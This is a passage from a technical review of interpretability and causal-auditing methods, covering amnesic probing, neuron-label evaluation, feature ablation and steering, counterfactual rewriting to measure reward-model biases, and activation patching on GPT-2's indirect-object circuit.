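The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. But a model can encode a property without using it, so researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the model uses it.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by erasing properties from BERT, a language model that predicts words from the rest of a sentence. Their procedure was:

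1. Train a linear probe to read a property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train another probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the cleaned activations.
5. Repeat the experiment with the same number of random directions removed, because any removal can do damage.

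BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal. The table shows four of the six properties they tested.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Word accuracy after erasing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
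| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Erasing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT was using something in the erased directions. Erasing phrase ends did no damage, although a probe could detect them well. The result for grammatical dependencies is harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues conclude that these dependencies are important, but removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations was almost as destructive as erasing them.

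Even the result for phrase ends depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting, as it could in this experiment. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about phrase ends lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase ends slightly when it has to work out a missing word. It may also use them in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

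Erasing a property can also remove whatever correlates with it. In the invented reward model, the tone probe detects spelling, so erasing "tone" would erase spelling and change the scores. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses tone. To check for this problem, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the true value of the erased property and retrained the later layers. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical dependencies, so erasing dependencies had also removed other information.

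### Testing the labels of neurons

GPT-4 has written labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Each label is scored by the correlation between the neuron's actual activity and the activity GPT-4 predicts from the label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the best labels, all with scores of at least 0.8. On new sentences, the neurons responded to only 64% of the phrases that their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

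The scores were high because GPT-4 computed each one from ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest texts all contain "2000", so only a random text could reveal the mistake. If 1% of texts mention 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The choice of texts also affects the scores of sparse autoencoder features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random snippets alone than on a mixture of random and top-activating ones, though the features still outperformed the baselines.

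Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affected GPT-2 XL's answers. If certain neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers made such swaps in tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. They chose the neurons by GPT-4's labels, at random, or by how closely each neuron's activity tracked the concept in the test inputs.

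On most tasks, neurons chosen by label did no better than random ones, though those chosen by labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by activity did far better than either, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. Co-occurrence was therefore a useful guide to causes here, but the labels summarized it poorly. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, which suggests that one neuron is too small a unit to explain.

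### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

If a good label score showed that a feature matters to what a model has learned, features from an untrained network should score badly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They scored each label by marking words in a text and asking a language model whether those words had activated the feature.

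In many settings, the trained and random networks got similar scores. For the largest model, their AUROC curves overlapped, while a control given new random numbers as input for each occurrence of a word scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

Features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words. The examples that most strongly activated one feature all contained the word "small", and its label described adjectives of size. A random network passes on information about which word it received, so it can have a real, easily labelled feature for "small" without having learned anything about size. In the later layers of the trained networks, some features responded to many different words and still had accurate labels. Heap and colleagues conclude only that an average label score does not show that a sparse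 autoencoder has found something learned. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

### Concepts that a neuron encodes by their absence

A label based on the strongest examples can also be correct but incomplete. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied image-classifier neurons that are more active when a concept is absent. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activity. A network can do this with a negative weight from whatever detects the concept, plus some other input that keeps the neuron active when the concept is absent.

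One group of neurons responds to Border Collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. The images that activate these neurons most show Border Collies and no Leonbergers, so the suppression can't be discovered from them. Hesse and colleagues instead look at the least activating image patches, then test them by intervention. In the classifier VGG19, the average activity of the neurons on their 100 strongest images was 2.98. Pasting a random patch into a corner reduced it to 2.68, and pasting in one of the least activating patches reduced it to 0.94.

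A model can use the absence of a concept as evidence, and a correction that overlooks this can leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, appeared with a coloured patch. A standard correction penalised the classifier for treating the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign, but the classifier could still treat the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. When the researchers put patches on the malignant photographs instead, the classifier got only 17% of them right. Penalising it for using either the patch or its absence raised this to 43%. Hesse and colleagues tested only image models and leave language models to future work.

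### Ablating and steering a single feature

Ablation tests whether a feature is needed. The researcher sets its strength f to zero, or to its average, and measures the change in some output m for an input x:

m(x | do(f = 0)) − m(x)

In a test of grammar, for example, m could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Steering tests whether a feature is enough to produce a behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction, αv, to the activations and checks whether the behaviour appears.

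Ablation and steering can give conflicting results even when both tests are done correctly. For example, a model might refuse a request if either feature A or feature B is active. When both are active, ablating A changes nothing, because B still causes the refusal, but steering A on during a harmless request produces a refusal. If the model instead refuses only when both are active, ablating A stops the refusal, but steering A on alone does not cause one. An ablation can also appear to have no effect if later parts of the network compensate for the missing feature. A null result from either test is therefore weak evidence that the feature plays no part.

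Steering also depends on choosing a suitable strength, α. If α is too small, nothing happens, but if it is too large, the activations take values that the model never produces by itself, and its output may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Steering in a straight line can cause the same problem. Some networks arrange the days of the week in a circle, so a straight line from one day to another passes through the inside of the circle, where there are no days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering along the curve moves the model's outputs smoothly from one concept to the other.

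Some concepts are easy to decode but hard to steer. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which linear probes were accurate but steering along the same directions did not reliably change behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes similar research by Park and colleagues, in which a direction carried information about a variable but did not control the model's choices. Such a direction may be a by-product of the computation. But steering could also fail because its strength is unsuitable or because the concept's representations lie along a curve, so a failure does not prove that the model does not use the concept.

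*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, adds an intermediate test. Suppose a probe seems to read the position of whichever object the robot has been told to pick up, but the target in its training data was always a red mug. The probe may only be tracking the mug. The test is to change the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl" and check, without retraining the probe, whether its reading changes to the bowl's position. A probe that passes responds to which object the instruction names, but only changing the activations can show whether the robot's actions depend on the information the probe reads.

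Steering sometimes works well. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), researchers added probe directions to the activations of models that describe road scenes. This could change a model's answer about the targeted concept as expected while the rest of its description stayed accurate. Where this worked, the probe had found a direction that the model could use.

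### An audit of sparse autoencoder features

Ablation and steering are easiest to interpret when the researcher knows in advance what the network represents. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 numbers and represents 22 of those features well. Bal trained sparse autoencoders on it and counted a true feature as recovered if some direction in the autoencoder matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means perfect alignment. Bal called the matching autoencoder feature causally inert if it was never active when the true feature was present, because ablating it could then have no effect.

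In a rerun under stricter controls, all 22 features in the well-trained autoencoder passed the geometric test, and 2 of them (9%) were inert. In a deliberately degraded autoencoder, 18 passed, and 3 of those (17%) were inert. Most of the recovered features were therefore active when they should have been. An earlier run had found 17 of 22 (77%) inert in the degraded autoencoder. Bal's abstract presents that figure as a share of the features that passed, but it is a share of all 22 closest matches, and only about a tenth of the matches in that autoencoder had passed.

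The inert features were close matches, and the two in the good autoencoder had cosine similarities above 0.999. The toy network had stored some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions along the same line. The autoencoder learned one feature for each line, and because its strengths cannot be negative, this feature was active for only one member of the pair. The geometric test ignores the sign, so it counted both members as recovered.

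When Bal forced one of these shared features to a negative value, the output for the missing member rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A feature that was useless for detecting that member could therefore steer its output very effectively, although only at a value the autoencoder would never assign.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from toy networks, and the rerun trained each autoencoder only once. Bal also tested a published autoencoder for GPT-2 on 83 concepts. Only 7 passed a looser threshold of 0.5, and 1 of those was inert. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how often this happens in real language models.

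### What labels are useful for

Despite these results, labels can still be useful for some purposes, because a label can predict when a feature will be active even if the feature has no effect on the output. A thermometer reading helps a doctor detect an infection even though the reading doesn't cause it. Similarly, a probe that detects a concept can serve as a warning sign as long as the correlation holds. Whether such labels help people predict a model's behaviour is a separate empirical question.

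Labels can also help researchers choose which experiments to run. Huang and colleagues consider them useful for exploring hypotheses, despite their results. Marks and colleagues used them this way on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies. Gender perfectly predicted profession in the training data, so the classifier could not learn from that data that gender was the wrong cue. The researchers estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature affected the classifier's output, and a person then inspected the influential features. Ablating the features that the person judged irrelevant to profession improved the classifier's performance on data where gender no longer predicted profession.

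## How can editing an input show which attribute changed the output?

Ablation and steering require access to a model's activations. An auditor who can only submit text and read the output can still intervene by making a counterfactual edit, a change to the input meant to alter only one attribute. The hard part is making sure the edit doesn't change other attributes too.

### Edits written by people

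For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal (the food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five crowdworkers then labelled the aspects in each text, and five gave it a star rating. For 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the aspect now had the intended value. The finished dataset contains 15,089 texts.

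Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict star ratings and used the pairs of reviews to estimate each aspect's average treatment effect on BERT's predictions. The table compares these effects with the changes in people's ratings.

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in people's ratings (stars) | Change in BERT's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
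| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

BERT ranked the aspects in the same order as people did, but service and ambiance affected its ratings more.

The edits also made it possible to test explanation methods by checking whether they could predict how each edit would change BERT's output. The best method overall was a simple baseline that found a different real review with the labels the edited review should have, and used BERT's output for that review as the prediction. The concept-erasing procedure from amnesic probing predicted the direction of the effects equally well. TCAV, a variant of SHAP and a comparison of group averages all did worse. The test somewhat favoured the baseline, because it used both the direction of the edit and predicted labels for every aspect, while TCAV used neither.

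Even human edits can change more than the intended aspect. Workers often had to change much of a review to meet their goal. The labels confirm that the other three aspects stayed the same, but they don't cover length or style.

### One rewrite or two

Language models can write edits cheaply. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite about 25,000 film reviews twice each for roughly $60. However, GPT-4o also makes changes nobody asked for. For example, it nearly always corrects typos.

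Reber and colleagues compare three ways to estimate the effect of an attribute W on a reward R. Re(y, w) is response y rewritten so that W has the value w.

- **Naive:** compare the average rewards of responses with and without the attribute, as the auditor did in the invented example.
- **Single rewrite:** compare each response with its rewrite. For a response that has the attribute, this is R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)). For one that lacks it, it is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y).
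- **Double rewrite:** rewrite the rewrite to restore the original value of the attribute, then compare the two rewrites. For a response that has the attribute, this is R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)). For one that lacks it, it is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

With either rewriting method, the analyst then averages over all responses. The double rewrite is the method they call RATE.

To test these methods, they chose an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They then added typos to some words, but only in the reviews that began with a vowel. The table shows the scores of two reviews.

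| Review | Begins with a vowel | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With typos | Yes | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Without typos | No | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The first review begins "It wsa great to see smoe". GPT-4o removed "It" to make the review begin with a consonant, but also corrected the spelling. The single rewrite therefore gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which looks like a penalty for beginning with a vowel. The second rewrite restored "It" but not the typos, so the double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

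For the second review, the single rewrite gives 0 and the double rewrite gives −0.1. Across the two reviews, the estimated effect is −2.4 with the naive method, −1.0 with single rewrites and −0.05 with double rewrites.

The original and the second rewrite have the same value of the attribute, so any difference between their scores must come from other changes the rewriter made. For the first review, that difference is 2.0 points. Reber and colleagues found a similar shift across a dataset of chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to change their sentiment. An auditor can run this check on any attribute to see whether single rewrites are safe to rely on.

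### When the rewriter's errors cancel

The proof that double rewriting works divides a response's attributes into the target W, the attributes Z that the rewriter never changes, and the attributes ξ that it might change. It makes two assumptions:

1. The rewriter's changes to ξ follow the same distribution whichever way it is changing W.
2. The reward is a sum, R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ), so the effect of ξ does not depend on W or Z.

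Let e be the average value of R₂ after a rewrite. If both versions are rewrites, the one with the attribute has an expected score of R₁(1, Z) + e, and the one without it has R₁(0, Z) + e. Subtracting the second from the first removes e and leaves the effect of W. With a single rewrite, one of the two texts is the original, which keeps its own value of R₂(ξ), so the R₂ terms don't cancel.

The first assumption fails if the rewriter makes different mistakes in each direction. The invented reward model gives 2 points to replies without typos and ignores tone. If the rewriter spells carefully when it makes a reply friendly but adds a typo whenever it makes one curt, every friendly rewrite scores 2 and every curt one scores 0. Double rewriting then gives tone an effect of 2 points. If half the original replies are friendly, single rewriting gives 1.6 and the naive method gives 1.2. The true effect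 is 0, so double rewriting has the largest error even though it is the most elaborate method.

Reber and colleagues published a similar example, a reply listing what a degree in criminal justice prepares people to do. When GPT-4o made the reply's sentiment negative, it changed "able to" to "unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When GPT-4o made the sentiment positive again, the score rose to 0.109. Double rewriting attributes the whole difference of 0.070 to positive sentiment, although the edit also reversed a factual claim.

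Another reply asked the user to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. When told to make the reply more positive, GPT-4o explained what the service was, and the second rewrite was still an explanation. The original reply scored 0.077, the first rewrite 0.108 and the second 0.094, so the single rewrite gives an effect of 0.031 and the double rewrite only 0.014. Double rewriting can therefore remove the effect of an unwanted change if the second rewrite keeps that change, but not if the second rewrite reverses it.

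The second assumption fails if attributes interact. Suppose another reward model gives a point for friendliness, but only to replies without typos. If 60% of the replies are typo-free, the average effect of friendliness is 0.6 points. A rewriter that corrects every typo would make every pair typo-free, so double rewriting would give an estimate of 1 point. Reber and colleagues present their two assumptions as sufficient conditions for the method to work, which doesn't guarantee that it always will.

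### Tests with a known answer

In the full vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues used FsfairX, an open reward model based on Llama 3, and varied how many words had typos. As typos became more common, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

A second test used a sentiment classifier, which should not respond to the length of a review, in place of the reward model. The test used 11 datasets of about 9,000 film reviews each. In the first dataset, half the reviews of each sentiment were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly across the datasets. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but became more negative as the correlation between length and sentiment grew, and the double-rewrite estimate barely changed.

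Auditors can use the same design when they do not know the true effect. Reber and colleagues estimated how helpfulness affects the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, while making helpful replies in the data increasingly likely to be complex. The naive estimate rose as this correlation grew stronger. Both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewriting estimate varied less. A stable estimate can still be wrong. For example, with the rewriter that adds typos to curt replies, the estimated effect of tone would be 2 points in every dataset.

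### How much of the length bias is real?

Many researchers have reported that reward models give higher scores to longer responses. When Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models on ordinary datasets, the naive estimates of length's effect were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates. They suggest that the apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases in the reward model FsfairX, including length bias. By the double-rewrite estimate, it reduced length bias less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

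Other evidence suggests that length bias persists. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that problems with length remain in five high-quality reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports that FsfairX picked the better of two responses 95.1% of the time when it was longer, but only 77.9% when it was shorter.

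The figures for FsfairX are correlational, because the two sets contain different questions and the second could be harder. But a smaller reward model called GRM scored 89.9% and 89.3% on the same sets, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Subtracting a small penalty for each character also raised FsfairX's accuracy on the second set to 85.1%, but lowered it to 93.5% on the first.

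These results are compatible if FsfairX responds partly to something that usually accompanies length, such as formatting or detail. A penalty on length would also offset the effect of that other attribute. An instruction to make an answer longer and change nothing else may only add padding, which could have a smaller effect. The double-rewrite estimates also show that length has a smaller effect, but not necessarily that it has none.

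*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) handles the rewriter's side effects differently. It uses lengthening and shortening edits to find how a reward model represents length, while a separate part of the training objective captures changes that all the rewrites share. It then adjusts the reward model's final layer so that the model depends less on attributes such as length and confidence. This raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 percentage points across five reward models on a benchmark where the better answer has the plainer style. The improvement suggests that at least some of the dependence on style was real, but it does not isolate the effect of length.

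### Searching for attributes to test

RATE needs an auditor who already suspects an attribute. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the search:

1. A language model reads several responses to a prompt, with their rewards, and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones.
2. Another language model adds each attribute to existing responses, and the reward model scores the results.
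3. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the versions with and without the attribute.
4. The search keeps attributes that raise the reward but make the response worse according to the judge. A language model then proposes variations on them, and the cycle repeats.
5. The researchers test the surviving attributes on new prompts, using rewriting models from three companies.

The first step is correlational, and the later ones are experiments. Wang and colleagues applied the search to Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led a major benchmark for reward models. The search produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which passed the final test for both the reward model and the judge.

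The experiments sometimes revealed effects that the correlations did not indicate. In one search, a sampled response happened to contain a typo, and a language model proposed typos as an attribute. Adding typos lowered the reward by 0.40 points on average, and repeating words lowered it by 0.76. But extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91, and triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. None of the original responses had triple spaces, so comparing labelled groups could not have shown that they raise the reward.

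In another search, Wang and colleagues used questions about events that never happened and found that the reward model might favour invented quotations from officials. They then tested a broader attribute, specific but false details about the event. These details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, while the judge preferred the false version in 16% of cases. An attribute that passes a test may therefore be a special case of a broader attribute that the model responds to.

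Effects can also depend on the prompt. Of seven kinds of formatting, the reward model favoured only bold text on a broad mixture of prompts, but it also strongly favoured lists when the prompts asked for how-to guides.

To save money, Wang and colleagues used the unedited response as the version without the attribute, so they relied on single rewrites. They told the three rewriting models not to correct mistakes in the response, and looked for agreement among the models. Agreement is useful if the models make different errors, but it would not reveal an error that all three share, such as correcting typos. Some of the unedited responses, as many as a third in one case, already had the attribute, which would tend to make its effect look smaller.

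### Adding and removing a proposed attribute

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) tests explanations of why one response scored higher than another response to the same prompt. A language model reads both responses and proposes attributes that might explain the difference. A second language model then adds each attribute to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An attribute passes both tests if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

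For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", one proposed attribute was answering the question directly before giving any context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring response raised its score from 0.297 to 3.031. Moving the answer to the end of the higher-scoring response lowered its score from 7.062 to 5.750. The attribute passed both tests. But the lower-scoring response was muddled and included the claim that cattle have wings. The added sentence made it clearer and more correct as well as more direct, so the order of the answer may account for only part of the increase. Moving the answer in the higher-scoring response is a cleaner test of order, and it changed the score by about half as much.

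He and colleagues tested three attributes for each of 300 pairs of responses. They compared GPT-4o's attributes with those from three smaller explainers and an older method that picks attributes from a fixed list. The smaller explainers first learned to imitate GPT-4o, then trained on test results to favour attributes that had passed both tests over ones that had not. The table shows how often attributes passed both tests.

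| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | Smaller explainers, imitation only | Smaller explainers, after training on test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 31.8–33.0% | 44.4–48.4% |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 23.1% | 35.0% | 25.5–27.7% | 38.0–41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2% | 38.1% | 35.9–39.9% | 42.9–45.3% |

GPT-4o's attributes were much better as descriptions than as causes. A judge model given only one of these attributes could pick the higher-scoring response 75% to 79% of the time. Most of the attributes therefore described a real difference between the two responses, but only 35% to 38% passed both tests.

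The tests are also fairly easy to pass, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. Edits that moved the score up or down at random would pass each test half the time and both a quarter of the time. A control with random edits would show how many passes are due to chance. The improvement from training is stronger evidence that the explainers learned something about the reward models. The evaluation also used a different rewriting model from the one used in training, so the explainers could not succeed merely by learning how one model rewrites text.

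He and colleagues then used the explanations to correct the reward models. For RM-Mistral, they identified six suspicious attributes, such as repeating the user's details, and added these attributes to worse responses in the training data. Further training on this data raised the model's accuracy on a test of reward hacking (getting high scores without better answers) from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations account for less than a third of the gain.

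### Average effects and minimal edits

An average effect does not tell people what would have changed the decision in their own case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations for that purpose. A minimal counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input x that would produce a different decision:

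minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here, f is the decision and d measures the distance between two inputs. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that they would have got the loan if their income had been £2,000 higher. Wachter and colleagues discuss using such explanations to understand decisions, contest them and obtain better ones in future.

The smallest edit that changes an outcome may involve an attribute that has little effect on average. Suppose a reward model gives 3 points for a correct answer and 0.1 for a bulleted list. Response A is correct and has a list, so it scores 3.1. Response B is correct and has no list, but gains 0.05 from other attributes and scores 3.05. Removing A's list lowers its score to 3.0, so B wins. "A won because of its list" is true of this comparison, although correctness has 30 times the effect on scores. An auditor who collected such explanations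 from many close comparisons might wrongly conclude that the model mostly rewards formatting.

The answer also depends on how the analyst measures distance. Changing a single digit could make response A incorrect, which would also make B the winner. If the analyst counts changed characters, that edit may be smaller than removing the list, and the minimal explanation would then be about correctness.

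### Attributes that cannot change alone

An editor who makes a reply more helpful usually adds information, which makes the reply longer. Double rewriting does not separate helpfulness from length, because making the reply less helpful removes words and making it helpful again adds words back. The change in length therefore depends on the direction of the edit, so the first assumption fails.

The analyst has to decide which effect to measure. If the editor may change the length, the edit measures the total effect of making replies more helpful, including any effect of the extra words. If the length has to stay fixed, the edit measures the effect of replacing less useful words with more useful ones. A developer who wants to know how a reward model will score more helpful replies in practice needs the total effect. Testing whether padding alone would earn a higher score requires a separate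 edit that adds words but no information.

Shinoda and colleagues tried to hold such attributes fixed inside the model. They found neurons whose activity correlated with length, bold text and three other features of style, then set those neurons to their median values for every response. In the causal literature, the remaining difference in score between two responses is called a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of one factor while another stays at a chosen value. Setting the neurons to these values barely changed FsfairX's accuracy on the questions where the better response was the shorter one, from 77.9% to 78.0%. One possible reason is that length does not affect the score mainly through the neurons that correlate with it.

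Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, address the problem during training. They note that editing an answer for clarity may also change its length, so a reward model trained on such edits could learn to reward length instead. They therefore also pair the original and edited answers with an unrelated question and train the model to score them equally. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the model should learn not to reward the difference in length. Together with edits that improve or worsen one quality at a time, this raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark by up to 5.4%.

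Vague attributes cause a related problem, because different instructions for changing the same attribute produce different edits. Reber and colleagues note that an auditor could tell the editor to make a response "more helpful", or to make it more helpful by providing additional relevant information or clarification. The second instruction is more precise, but it rules out making the response more helpful by shortening it. Two auditors could therefore report different effects of "helpfulness" on the same reward model without either making a mistake. Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples of the rewrites and revising the instruction until it produces the intended change.

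For some texts, no instruction will work because the attribute does not apply. One chatbot reply in Reber and colleagues' data asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. The question has no clear sentiment, and after two rewrites the clothes were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The researchers checked for such cases by hand and used only datasets in which the attribute consistently made sense.

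## What does activation patching establish about a model's internal causes?

Editing a prompt can show that an attribute changed the output, but not which parts of the model carried the effect. To find those parts, researchers use activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The model computes everything after that point as usual, and the researchers measure how the output changes.

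### One swap in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and at that value the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

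GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. To test head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from 0), a researcher can do the following:

1. Run the model on the sentence above, the clean prompt, and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", and save the output of head 9.9.
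3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the output of head 9.9 with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" has fallen.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) swapped head 9.9's activation from the corrupted run into the clean one for 1,000 pairs of prompts. The logit difference fell by only 0.29 on average, so the head seems to play a small part. But when they made the opposite swap, the logit difference rose by 2.58.

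### Noising and denoising

Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two are not symmetric.

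They imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are all necessary. Denoising picks out only the neuron. Restoring the head's output does not recover "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron does, because its clean value already reflects everything the model computed before it. A researcher who relied on denoising alone would miss the head.

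### The interaction term

The gap between the two results has an exact formula. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, M the component and Y the output measure. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the clean prompt when M is set to the value it has on the corrupted prompt.

Noising effect: Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Denoising effect: Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction term:

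INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The noising effect is therefore the denoising effect plus INT. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, because it passes through M while everything that bypasses M keeps its corrupted value. INT measures how much the effect of M depends on what the rest of the model is processing. A transformer always has a bypass, because each head adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that also carries earlier results directly to later layers.

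Suppose two components, A and B, are both on for the clean prompt and both off for the corrupted one. The output is 1 either when at least one is on (an OR gate) or only when both are on (an AND gate). The table shows what happens when a researcher patches A.

| Gate | Y(a) | Y(a′) | Clean run with A off | Corrupted run with A on | Noising effect | Denoising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
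| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

With an OR gate, noising misses both components, just as ablating one of two redundant refusal features has no effect.

Head 9.9 resembles a component of an OR gate. Its denoising effect is 2.575 and its interaction term is −2.281, which leaves a noising effect of 0.294. It ranks first among the 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. Head 9.6, which has the same function, has the second-highest denoising effect (1.085), but its noising effect is negative (−0.473), which makes it look like one of the three most harmful heads.

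### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed one with 26 heads for this task. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. They found that the circuit works in roughly three steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-Inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then reduce later heads' attention to "John". Finally, three Name Mover heads, including 9.9 and 9.6, copy the remaining name to the output.

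When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, supplied the right answer instead. They suggest that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. As in the OR gate, redundancy can hide a component's importance, since noising one Name Mover does little damage if another head can supply "Mary". However, the compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the original's contribution, leaving about 30% of its effect visible.

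The OR gate explains only some of the backup heads. After Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all three Name Movers, the noising effect of backup head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as the OR gate predicts. Head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. But four of the eight backup heads behave much like Name Movers, and three of those four had almost the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working, even though all three had negative interaction terms. A negative term therefore suggests some redundancy, but does not show which components are redundant with each other. Researchers have to patch heads together to find that out, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, not counting larger groups.

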